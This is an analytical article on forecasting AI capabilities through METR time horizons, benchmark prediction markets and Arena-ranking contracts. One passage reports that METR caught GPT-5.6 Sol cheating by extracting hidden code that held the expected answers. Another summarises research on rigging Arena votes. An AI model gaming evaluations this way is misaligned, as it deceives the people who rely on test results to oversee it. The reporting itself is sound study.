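The May record was 3 hours 6 minutes, by an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It came three days before the wave closed and accounted for most of the growth the experts had expected by December. A record that has stood for some time is a poor starting point for a trend line, because the next model may soon break it. Fitting the line to many models by release date avoids most of this problem.

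METR's next measurement, reported in June, was hard to use because the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating (METR, 2026). They detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model run with the same tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment that adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that is right, Cotra's January forecast was too low and her February guess too high, at least so far.

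LEAP's 3.4 hours is a forecast of the 80% horizon, so it can't be compared directly with a working week. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon. If the working week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same ratio holds, the 80% horizon is now around seven hours, twice what the experts expected. This conversion is rough, but the experts' forecast would be too low even if the conversion were off by a third.

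### Where trend lines fail

Forecasters who expect scores to flatten near the top of a scale still have to guess where. Many participants in the AI Digest survey reasoned that scores on SWE-bench Verified were climbing steeply and would soon level off around 90%, but the scores levelled off around 81%. Epoch AI found this puzzling, since models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, and suggested that it might just be chance.

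The time horizon has no such limit in principle, but the set of tasks used to measure it does. METR said in its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that even the enlarged set was nearly too easy, and it warns that it cannot reliably use the set to measure horizons above 16 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also start to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 20% cut equals only about five or six weeks of progress. The wide confidence interval is a far bigger problem for anyone drawing a trend line through the latest point.

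A benchmark can also turn out to be faulty. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog cites OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified has flawed tests and that some of its solutions were in models' training data. The reader also describes a METR study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. When the maintainers' decisions replaced the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's implied time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to 8. A trend line through the old scores could still predict the next official score, but it would no longer predict how well models fix software.

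Changes in how companies train their models can also make trend lines inaccurate. In an April 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. They attributed it to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering. A line fitted to earlier models would have missed this speedup. Trend lines can also overestimate progress. *METR Time Horizons* argued that the tenfold yearly growth in METR's horizon would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer increase it so quickly. If METR's horizon is still doubling every 3.6 months, that slowdown has not happened yet.

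AI may now be changing the trend by helping to build its successors. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the estimate is right, forecasts that extend the trend from 2024 and 2025 will be too low. Forecasts that assume the feedback will keep strengthening rely on about a year of data.

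Even a correct forecast of the time horizon may be a poor guide to useful work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR included tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The writer Ramez Naam makes a broader criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's own research and 9 minutes in Google's. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long.

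Naam's extrapolation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Among the models METR has tested, a five-point rise in the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The index has risen by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's figures and 16.4 on OpenAI's, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At those rates the horizon would double every 4.3 or 3.7 months, which supports the faster trend on benchmarks.

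It is less clear that performance on real work is keeping up. In the same OpenAI figures, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. These gains are large, but success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. Some of Naam's gap was predictable, because METR times people who are new to a task, and he notes that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

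### Whether people improve on the trend

So far, little evidence suggests that crowds forecast AI scores better than an up-to-date trend line. The AI Digest participants clearly beat a forecast of "no change", but Epoch AI's review does not compare their medians with a mechanical extrapolation, and some of the better forecasts were probably extrapolations themselves. On RE-Bench, forecasters who came close to the eventual score tended to cite past rates of improvement, while those who were far too low gave little reasoning. The faster trend was available to LEAP's experts, but their forecasts were well below it.

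People who expected progress to be faster than the trend have not been reliably more accurate. A graph in *AI 2027* showed the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but the record was still 1.5 hours in April 2026. *AI 2027* also projected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%, according to a commenter on *tdko's Shortform*.

The evidence in favour of judgement is thinner. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected FrontierMath to finish 2025 clearly above 50% and thought 75% was reasonable, partly because of simulations run on the few scores available. The crowd's forecast of 40% was much better. Cotra was right to go above the long-run trend in January 2026, but she added only about four hours. Steinhardt had made his MMLU forecast for 2023 in a similar way, adjusting a trend line for something specific he knew about the models.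 In each case, people helped by deciding which past scores to extend and how far. Without a written record of the unadjusted trend, it is hard to tell how often such decisions make forecasts worse.

AI Digest's survey for 2026, which closed on January 25, allows a cleaner test because it includes a question on METR's doubling time itself. Manifold's play-money copy of that question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, had a median of just under four months in March, close to the 3.6 months reported in November. Its copy of another survey question, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, had a median of about 174 in April. Both questions settle on data up to December 31. For the doubling-time question, METR's new tasks count only if they are a clear successor to the old ones and about as difficult at each length.

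## Contracts on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath scores

Exchanges often list several contracts on one benchmark. One pays if the best score reaches 50% by the deadline, another if it reaches 60%, and so on. Together, their prices give a probability for each range of scores, so we can compare a market directly with a trend line. Several sites have hosted forecasts on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, and FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems.

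### The two tests and their top scores

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, and about 14% of them require the model to understand an image. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data, built it with nearly 1,000 specialists and described it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

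A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Models may run Python code while they work, and they submit each answer as a short program. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) places 295 of the current 338 problems in Tiers 1–3 and the other 43, which are harder, in Tier 4.

| Best score | HLE | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | FrontierMath, Tier 4 |
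|---|---|---|---|
| First results | 9% | 2% | |
| March 2025 | 18.8% | | |
| Start of 2026 | 38.3% | 40.7% | 31% |
| May 2026 | 46.4% | 52.4% | 47.9% |
| June 2026, after corrections | | About 87% | About 88% |
| September 2026 | | | 98% |

A Google DeepMind system made up of several cooperating agents scored the 47.9%. OpenAI reported the 98% itself, in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

### Reading a forecast from a set of prices

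Kalshi has nine open contracts on the highest HLE score before December 31, 2026. Octagon's *Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam before Dec 31, 2026?* (2026), a page on a site that tracks Kalshi, lists the buyers' and sellers' prices on May 21. The midpoints were 83.5 cents for "at least 50%", 55.5 cents for "at least 60%" and 30.5 cents for "at least 70%". Any score of at least 60% is also at least 50%, so the difference between the first two prices is the probability of a score from 50% to just under 60%.

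| Score | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 100 − 83.5 | 16.5% |
| 50% to just under 60% | 83.5 − 55.5 | 28% |
| 60% to just under 70% | 55.5 − 30.5 | 25% |
| 70% or more | 30.5 | 30.5% |

A trader can also bet on one of these bands by buying two contracts. Yes on "at least 60%" cost 56 cents and No on "at least 70%" cost 70 cents, or $1.26 for the pair. At least one always pays $1, and both pay if the score is at least 60% but below 70%, so the pair is equivalent to a 26-cent contract on that band alone.

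The median is the score that the best model is as likely to reach as to miss. It must be a little above 60%, because "at least 60%" cost slightly more than 50 cents. If the 25% in that band is spread evenly, the median is

60 + 10 × (55.5 − 50) / 25 = 62.2

Adding the contract on 65% changes this only to 61.7%. With all nine contracts, half of the probability lies between about 52% and 72%.

Using the last traded prices would have given an impossible probability of −21% for a score between 70% and 75%. Nobody had yet traded the contract on 70%, so Octagon showed its last price as zero, while the contract on 75% had last traded at 21 cents. Octagon also publishes probabilities from its own model, but they provide little independent check on the market because they are all within 3 points of its last price on the eight contracts that had traded.

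### A trend line and a poll for the same year

The top score on Scale AI's leaderboard rose from 18.8% in late March 2025 to 46.4% on May 6, 2026, or just over 2 points a month. Another eight months at that pace would bring it to about 62.5% at the end of December, almost exactly the market's median. But Octagon dates the leading model's release to March 2026, and extrapolating from release dates instead gives about 68%.

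A forecasting poll produced a similar figure three months earlier. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) opened on February 6, when the record was 38.3%. A day later, the crowd gave a 34% chance to a score of 50% to 55%, a 45% chance to 55% to 65%, and a 21% chance to 65% to 75%. The median of that forecast is about 59%, which also implies a rise of about 2 points a month.

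The poll's range was much narrower than the market's. It assigned no probability to a score below 50% or above 75%, while Kalshi's prices implied probabilities of 16.5% and 19.5% for those outcomes. After one day, the poll may have had only a handful of answers. The poll is still open, so it is too early to say which forecast was better. The market's median adds little to the trend line, but unlike the line, the market's prices show how uncertain traders were.

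### The crowds that expected too much in 2025

Forecasts of HLE scores for the end of 2025 were much too high. Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) asked for the best score on the full exam before 2026. In November 2025, its 14 forecasters had a median of 64.6%, with the middle half of their distribution between 50.6% and 75.1%. In February 2026, the highest score on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard was still 38.3%, so by that measure the median was at least 26 points too high.

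Extrapolating the trend would have been more accurate than the Metaculus median. Manifold's *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?* lists OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, at 8.8%, and a trader there reported 18.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025. At that pace, the score would have reached between 41% and 49% by the end of 2025, depending on how many months one counts between the two models. Even a forecast of no change from March would have been closer than the Metaculus median.

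Tools may explain some of the error. OpenAI's Deep Research, which browses the web, had already scored 26.6% in early 2025, about three times the score of the best models on Scale AI's leaderboard, so anyone who expected such systems to count had reason to forecast a higher score. Some of the 14 forecasters may also have answered in the spring and never updated their forecasts.

Play-money traders were closer but also too high. In August 2025, the 77 traders in Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* had a median forecast of about 53% and gave a 13% chance to a score between 30% and 40%, where the record apparently ended the year. The most extreme forecast was in Manifold's *Will AI achieve 85% or higher on the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark*, where five traders in April 2025 gave a 76% chance of reaching that score. The question runs until January 1, 2027,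 but in May 2026 the midpoint price for the same threshold on Kalshi was 6.5 cents.

### How a correction took GPT-5.5 Pro from 52% to 87%

Crowd forecasts of FrontierMath scores did well in 2025. Metaculus forecasters gave a 14% chance of a score above 85% before 2026, according to the related questions listed on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025). The median forecast in the AI Digest survey, a score of 40%, was almost exactly right. The 2026 forecasts are harder to judge because Epoch AI changed the test halfway through the year.

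Polymarket's *OpenAI GPT score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* (2026) had contracts on whether a GPT model would reach 45%, 50%, 60% or 70% on Tiers 1–3. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4% in April, enough for the two lower thresholds. Late that month, Yes on 70% cost 7 cents, according to Orrery's *Will any OpenAI GPT model score at least 70%*. On May 11, Epoch AI announced a review of the problems because GPT-5.5 had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. By mid-May, Yes on 70% cost 25 cents and Yes on 60% cost 66 cents, which implies a median forecast of about 64%.

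A trader could have made a useful estimate from that announcement. Suppose the model had failed all the faulty problems, because their official answers were wrong, and that it would solve the corrected ones as often as the sound ones. Its corrected score would then be

52.4 / (1 − 1/3) = 78.6

That is well above 70%, so 25 cents looks cheap. But the trader would also have been betting that Epoch AI would finish in time and that Polymarket would accept the new scores.

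Epoch AI released the corrected version of FrontierMath on June 12, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. When Epoch AI published an earlier article, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be conservative. On June 14, the company blog Digital Applied (2026) put GPT-5.5 Pro at about 87% on the new Tiers 1–3, citing a secondary leaderboard. The model's score had risen by 35 points, although its mathematical ability had not improved. Rankings stayed broadly the same, according to posts by Epoch AI collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, so the change would probably not have affected a contract on which model came first.

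Polymarket settles the contracts using Epoch AI's leaderboard, but its rules don't specify a version of the test. The model scored 52% on the old version and 87% on the new one. If Epoch AI listed the 87% before the deadline, the contracts on 60% and 70% should both have resolved Yes, but their final settlement is unconfirmed. The mid-May prices have an average Brier score of 0.34 if both resolved Yes and 0.25 if both resolved No. The implied median of 64% was far from both of the model's scores.

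Another Polymarket contract has even vaguer rules. As quoted in Struct's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?*, they require 90% on "the FrontierMath Exam" without naming a tier. GPT-6 Astra's 98% on Tier 4 would be enough if that tier counts on its own and traders accept OpenAI's figure. The 87% on Tiers 1–3 in June is below the threshold. The contract was open in June, with a deadline of December 31, 2026, and whether it has since settled is unconfirmed.

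### What the rules have to fix

The choice of leaderboard can decide an HLE contract. On May 20, 2026, the top score was 44.7% on one board and 46.4% on Scale AI's. A third, LLM Stats, listed GPT-5.5 Pro at 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 64.7%. The higher scores probably come from different test conditions, such as access to tools. A contract with a 60% threshold that accepted any published score could have paid out that day. Kalshi's contract relies on the Center for AI Safety's site, and it traded at about 56 cents, so traders did not think the 64.7% score had settled it.

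Polymarket settles its HLE contracts using Scale AI's leaderboard. Manifold also allows "other credible sources", which could include a company's own announcement. The rules for Manifold's market on an 85% score also accept preprints and allow unlimited computing power, but they forbid "external assistance" and leave unclear whether that includes web search.

Another problem is that some developers report HLE scores for the text questions only. Early in 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13% on those questions. The difference matters most when a score is near a contract's threshold. A model that gets 50% of the text questions and 35% of the image questions scores about 48% on the full exam, so a contract on "at least 50%" would resolve Yes if text-only scores count and No if the full exam is required.

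Scores also depend on who runs the test. Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's models have differed from OpenAI's own. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing time or a different subset of problems. Polymarket's contract on GPT models therefore excludes studies that are not on Epoch AI's leaderboard. Epoch AI's own testing methods also vary. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after technical trouble with its usual setup. That run raised the Tier 4 record from 19% to 31%.

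OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and can see many of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checked whether this access had helped. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems with shared solutions and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign of an unfair advantage. A contract could avoid this concern by using only the problems that Epoch AI withholds, but Tier 4 had only 20 of those, so each one changed the score by 5 percentage points.

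HLE has changed too. It started with 3,000 questions and now has 2,500, and its makers released a separate version, HLE-Rolling, in October 2025. A contract needs to name the version and specify whether a later correction can change the result. One Polymarket contract uses the first HLE score to appear on a named site for Anthropic's next Claude Opus model. In July 2026, a score of 55% or more was priced at 27 cents, according to Orrery's *Resolution path looks readable*.

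### How little money sets the price

By May 21, Kalshi's nine HLE contracts had a combined volume of about $2,270, more than half of it on the contracts for scores of at least 85% and at least 90%. The median depends mainly on the 60% and 65% contracts, which had volumes of $17.32 and $7.96. Buyers' and sellers' prices were only a cent apart, but that doesn't show how many contracts were on offer.

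Some Polymarket contracts are much larger. Accrue's *Will an Anthropic Claude model score at least 55%* lists $136,000 in volume for a contract on whether a Claude model would reach 45% on HLE by June 30, 2026. But volume overstates how much thought goes into a price. Struct's *Will OpenAI GPT score at least 35% on Humanity's Last Exam?* shows one person buying 1,250 Yes contracts at 99.9 cents, when the result was practically certain. That trade added more than $1,000 to the volume for a possible profit of $1.25.

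When the outcome is still in doubt, prices move a lot on small amounts of trading. In mid-May, the price of a contract on a GPT model reaching 50% on HLE rose 4.5 points to 38 cents on $94 of trading, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. Over about two days that month, Polymarket's price for 60% on FrontierMath fell from 66 to 59 cents on $866 of trading. At those rates, $300 would move a price by 2 to 14 points. This estimate is rough because news may have caused some of the movement and people were trading in both directions. If someone pushed the price of Kalshi's "at least 60%" contract down by 10 points and left the others alone, the implied median would fall from 62% to 59%.

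Thin trading can also leave obvious pricing mistakes in place. In early June, Accrue's *Will Google Gemini score at least 50% on the FrontierMath Benchmark?* showed Yes at 25 cents. On the same day, its *Will Google Gemini score at least 60% on the FrontierMath Benchmark?* showed Yes at 29 cents, although no model can reach 60% without reaching 50%. Someone who bought Yes on 50% and No on 60% would have paid 96 cents for a pair that always returns at least $1. The two prices may not have been available at the same moment, and the guaranteed profit on 100 pairs would have been only $4.

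## Monthly contracts on which company has the best model

Bets on which company leads attract far more money than the benchmark contracts. Polymarket runs monthly contracts on which company has the best AI model, and Kalshi runs monthly contracts on which model is on top. Both settle by the rankings on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which are based on users' votes. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) lists the results and volumes, using the exchanges' data. From August 2025 to October 2026, Polymarket's monthly contracts drew about $202 million in total and Kalshi's about $12 million.

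### Where the money goes

Polymarket's June 2026 contract drew $22.3 million by the time it settled. When it had drawn $5 million, 7,380 traders had made 127,002 trades, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, a page on Struct's tracking site. The average trade at that point was about $39.

As with the benchmark contracts, trading volume is a poor measure of how much thought went into the prices. The two busiest months were December 2025, with $36.3 million, and January 2026, with $29 million, and DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026) describes both as uncontested. Much of the trading is also in contracts on companies with almost no chance of winning. In October 2025, the contract on Microsoft drew $1.1 million and the contract on Google, the winner, drew $417,000, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of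 October?*. Many of those trades were probably near-certain bets on No.

Contracts with distant deadlines can draw very little money or millions of dollars. By mid-June, Polymarket's contract for the end of 2026 had drawn only $10,000 from 89 traders, as Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* shows. Kalshi's contract for the same date had passed $8.7 million by August 14, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026).

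### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then reveals the models' names, and only votes cast before that count towards the ranking. By spring 2026, Arena had collected more than 5.3 million of these votes.

Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a relative of the Elo ratings used in chess. Beating a strong opponent raises a score more than beating a weak one. Ignoring ties, a model with score *a* should beat a model with score *b* with probability

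1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

In early March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 4 points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By this formula, users would have preferred Anthropic's model 50.6% of the time. If Arena had relied only on direct contests between the two, it would have needed roughly 30,000 votes to distinguish a lead that small from chance. However small the lead, the contract pays $1 per share to traders who bet on the leading company and nothing to those who bet on the others.

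Users tend to favour longer answers with headings and bullet points, even when the reasoning is no better. Arena's style control setting estimates how much of a model's success comes from length and formatting, and removes it from the score. The main contracts on both exchanges use the ranking with style control off, so formatting can help a company win. In December 2025, Arena's default page had style control on, so it showed a different ranking from the one these contracts use.

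### One leaderboard, three winners

Polymarket has changed its rules several times. A version from January 2025 already used alphabetical order to break ties, according to a post by Mousterou (2025). The table shows later versions and Kalshi's current rules.

| Contract | Style control | Winner has the best | If tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, October 2025 | Off | Score | Alphabetical order of companies |
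| Polymarket, December 2025, companion contract | On | Score | Alphabetical order of companies |
| Polymarket, June 2026 | Off | Rank | Score, including hidden decimals, then alphabetical order |
| Polymarket, June 2026, companion contract | On | Rank | Score, including hidden decimals, then alphabetical order |
| Kalshi, December 2026 | Off | Rank | Score, then votes, then earlier release |

The companion contracts are smaller. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* lists $2.4 million for the December contract, and Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* showed about $1 million for the June contract while it was still open.

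Polymarket seems to have rewritten the June rules after listing the contract. Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model* quotes a version that uses the score and breaks ties by alphabetical order alone, while Polymarket Explorer quotes the rank-based version in the table.

Suppose Arena showed these invented figures at settlement, and all three models shared first rank because their scores were too close to separate.

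| Company | Score, style control off | With decimals | Score, style control on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,500 | 1,500.2 | 1,480 |
| xAI | 1,500 | 1,500.4 | 1,470 |
| Anthropic | 1,496 | 1,496.1 | 1,490 |

Someone who correctly predicted every number in the table could still lose by misreading the rules. Under the October 2025 rules, Google and xAI tie at 1,500, and Google wins because ties are broken alphabetically. Under the June 2026 rules, decimals count, so xAI wins. Anthropic wins the companion contract, which has style control on.

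DeFi Rate warned in April that the exchanges might pick different winners because Kalshi used the rank and Polymarket the score, but this is less likely than it sounds. Arena has usually defined a model's rank as one plus the number of models that are better by more than the margin of error. No model can beat the one with the highest score, so that model always ranks first, and Kalshi uses the score to break ties for first rank. If the exchanges read the same table, they can disagree only when the top scores are tied. But Kalshi reads it at 10 am Eastern Time and Polymarket at noon, so a new model that appears in between could win only on Polymarket.

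### February 2026

Google had won six months in a row before February 2026. On February 5, its Gemini 3 Pro led Arena with 1,487 points and an xAI model was second with 1,475, according to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same day. Claude Opus 4.6 was in first place by February 6 and was still there at the end of the month.

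A day before settlement, the Anthropic contract traded at 97 to 99 cents. That was accurate, but the leaderboard had given the same answer three weeks earlier. The prices four weeks and one week before settlement are unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether traders predicted the change. Such information goes out of date quickly. For example, when Good Judgment Open's forecasting poll opened on February 11, its background note still described Google's lead.

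Kalshi's traders also had to choose between two versions of the new model. The standard version stood at 85% and the "thinking" (reasoning) version at 17%. The standard version won in February, but the thinking version won in each of the next four months.

### How early the prices were right

Prices from other months give a rough idea of how far ahead traders could see.

| Polymarket contract | When | Eventual winner | Winner's price |
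|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Mid-month | Google | About 27% at most |
| March 2026 | Opening | Anthropic | 54% |
| April 2026 | Mid-month | Anthropic | 93.5% |
| June 2026 | 18 days before settlement | Anthropic | 89% |
| October 2026 | 18 days before settlement | Google | 70% |

DeFi Rate gives the same opening prices for March and April, but the releases it mentions alongside them fit March.

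The worst miss was in August 2025. OpenAI's price reached 73% mid-month, shortly after the company released GPT-5, but Google won. A 73% forecast for an outcome that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.53, about twice the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Kalshi's traders never gave the new OpenAI model more than about a 32% chance.

The best evidence in the market's favor comes from October 2026. Anthropic had won the previous eight months. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September but at first gave it only to selected testers, according to ASCII.jp's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か グーグル「Gemini 4 Argon」AstraやOpus 5.5超えるベンチマークも*. On October 13, 吳's *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (2026) reported Polymarket odds of 70% for Google, 23% for Anthropic, 3.5% for Meta and less than 1% for OpenAI. By October 23, paying subscribers could use Argon, according to Blaze Media's *Normal people want AI that lies less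 and protects more* (2026).

Google then announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on October 28 (PYMNTS, *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*), three days before settlement. Traders were right to favour Google more than two weeks earlier. It is less certain that they did so before the leaderboard showed Google in the lead, because Argon may already have been in first place on October 13.

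The "no change" baseline was right in 12 of the 14 months from September 2025 to October 2026, and wrong only in February and October 2026. A trader who relied on it in March would have given Anthropic a much higher probability than the opening price of 54%. But the baseline misses every change of leader, which is when a forecast would be most useful. Two changes are too few to show how often the market anticipates them.

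Forecasts in year-long contracts have swung back and forth. When Kalshi opened its 2025 contract in November 2024, traders expected ChatGPT to finish first, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets* (2025). At one point they gave xAI's Grok a 35% chance, but Google led at the end of the year. By then, traders also favoured Google for 2026.

On August 14, 2026, Kalshi's prices for the end of the year were 66.2% for Anthropic, 14.5% for OpenAI and 9.4% for xAI, which left about 10% for Google and everyone else. Polymarket's price for Google had been 14 cents in mid-June, on $288 of trading, according to Orrery's *Will Google have the best AI model*. On November 24, Google had three models near the top of Arena, and its price for the end of that month was 97%. Anthropic could still recover before the year-end contracts settle on December 31, but traders in August gave little weight to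 Google taking the lead, as it later did.

### Moving the ranking itself

Someone who holds a contract on Arena's ranking could try to change the ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tests two ways of doing this. The obvious one is to work out which anonymous answer comes from the favoured model, either from a hidden watermark in its text or with a program trained to recognise its style, and always vote for it. This is slow because the site has more than 190 models and only about 1% of contests involve any particular one. An attacker would have to go through about 10,000 contests to cast 100 useful votes.

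The more efficient method is to rig votes in every contest, including those without the favoured model. Arena estimates all the scores together, so a vote against a rival lowers the rival's score whichever model it faces. In simulations with about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

The attack was not carried out on the live site, and moving up the table is not the same as taking first place. Arena also has about three times as many votes now, so each one should count for less. The paper tested several defences and still called for more work on preventing rigging. Its results matter more now that traders as well as AI companies have a reason to cheat, particularly when the top two models are 4 points apart.

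Companies can also influence the ranking without fake votes. Arena sells private tests of unreleased models and has run more than 300 of them, according to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*. If a company tests ten equally good versions and each measured score is typically off by 5 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 8 points better than it is. New votes after release should correct that error. But if voters really do prefer some versions, perhaps because they are friendlier, the company can release one of those and keep the advantage, even if that version is no better at hard problems.

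Sacra argues that Arena can be trusted for commercial reasons. Its paid tests use the same anonymous voting as the public ranking, and any suspicion of special treatment would damage what it sells. This gives Arena a good reason to treat customers equally, but customers can still choose the version of their model that voters like best.

### When every listed contract loses

Kalshi's monthly contracts each name a model, and the exchange doesn't list every model that could win. In July, September and October 2026, all of them settled No, so everyone who had bought Yes lost. July's contracts had drawn $1.7 million. Polymarket paid holders of Anthropic in July and September, but a trader on Kalshi could have been right about the company and still lost because the winning version wasn't listed.

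Kalshi's market on the best coding model at the end of 2026 has the same gap, although it lists companies. It uses LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly rewrite the questions so that models can't memorise the answers. The company with the highest coding average at 10 am Eastern Time on December 31 wins, and later corrections don't count. If that company isn't one of the nine listed, all nine contracts pay nothing.

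In late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with a score of 85.99, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.94. Anthropic's contract cost nearly 60 cents, but 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that a panel of eight gave Anthropic a 35.0% chance of winning.

| Winner | Kalshi price | Panel's median |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nearly 60 cents | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | | 36.7% |
| An unlisted company | No contract | 9.5% |

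The article calls the eight both experts from different fields and an "AI panel", and it names none of them, so they may be people or AI models. Without a record of their earlier forecasts, there is little reason to trust them over the market price. Seven of the eight thought the most likely upset was a new OpenAI model in its Codex line, which specialises in programming. OpenAI already had four of the top six places, and its older GPT-5.2 Codex was less than half a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol. A new Codex model could plausibly close a two-point gap in four months.

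An unlisted company could also have won. Abacus.AI, which has no contract on Kalshi, was fifth with 82.47, using a modified version of a Chinese open model. But traders may have ignored this possibility. Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* lists undated prices of 59% for Anthropic, 28% for OpenAI and 13% for Google. These add up to 100%, leaving nothing for any other company, listed or unlisted.

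Octagon's own model had earlier estimated Anthropic's chance at 37.2%, close to the panel's estimate, when the market price was 49%. Octagon still found no compelling evidence that the price was wrong, because Anthropic was the favourite on both figures. But if the model's estimate was correct, a trader who bought at 49 cents would expect to lose about 12 cents per contract.

### First place and the pace of progress

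If every company released a model that scored 100 points higher than its last one, the ranking would stay the same, and the monthly contracts would pay out as if no model had improved.

The monthly winner can stay the same while AI capabilities improve, as happened in spring 2026. Kalshi paid out on the same version of Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of March, April, May and June. In April, Anthropic's newer Opus 4.7 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. In May, METR's record 80% time horizon doubled. The winner can also change when there has been little progress, because a new model needs only a few points to take first place.

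Which company leads also depends on the ranking used. In late November, Google led Arena with Carbon, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. Scores on that index can also change overnight when the models have not. The day before Carbon first topped it, the index's makers revised their method, and the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*.

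A monthly price is therefore a forecast of which company's answers Arena's users will prefer. That forecast may help a business choosing a chatbot supplier or an investor comparing AI companies, but it is of little use to a government that wants to know whether AI will be able to do a particular job next year.

Arena's scores show more about progress than its ranks do, because new models compete with older ones. The top score was 1,506 in April 2026 and 1,539 on November 24. If the scale stayed constant, users would prefer November's leader to April's about 55% of the time. This modest gain may reflect the questions people ask as much as the models, since two good answers to an easy question are hard to tell apart even if one model is much better at difficult work.

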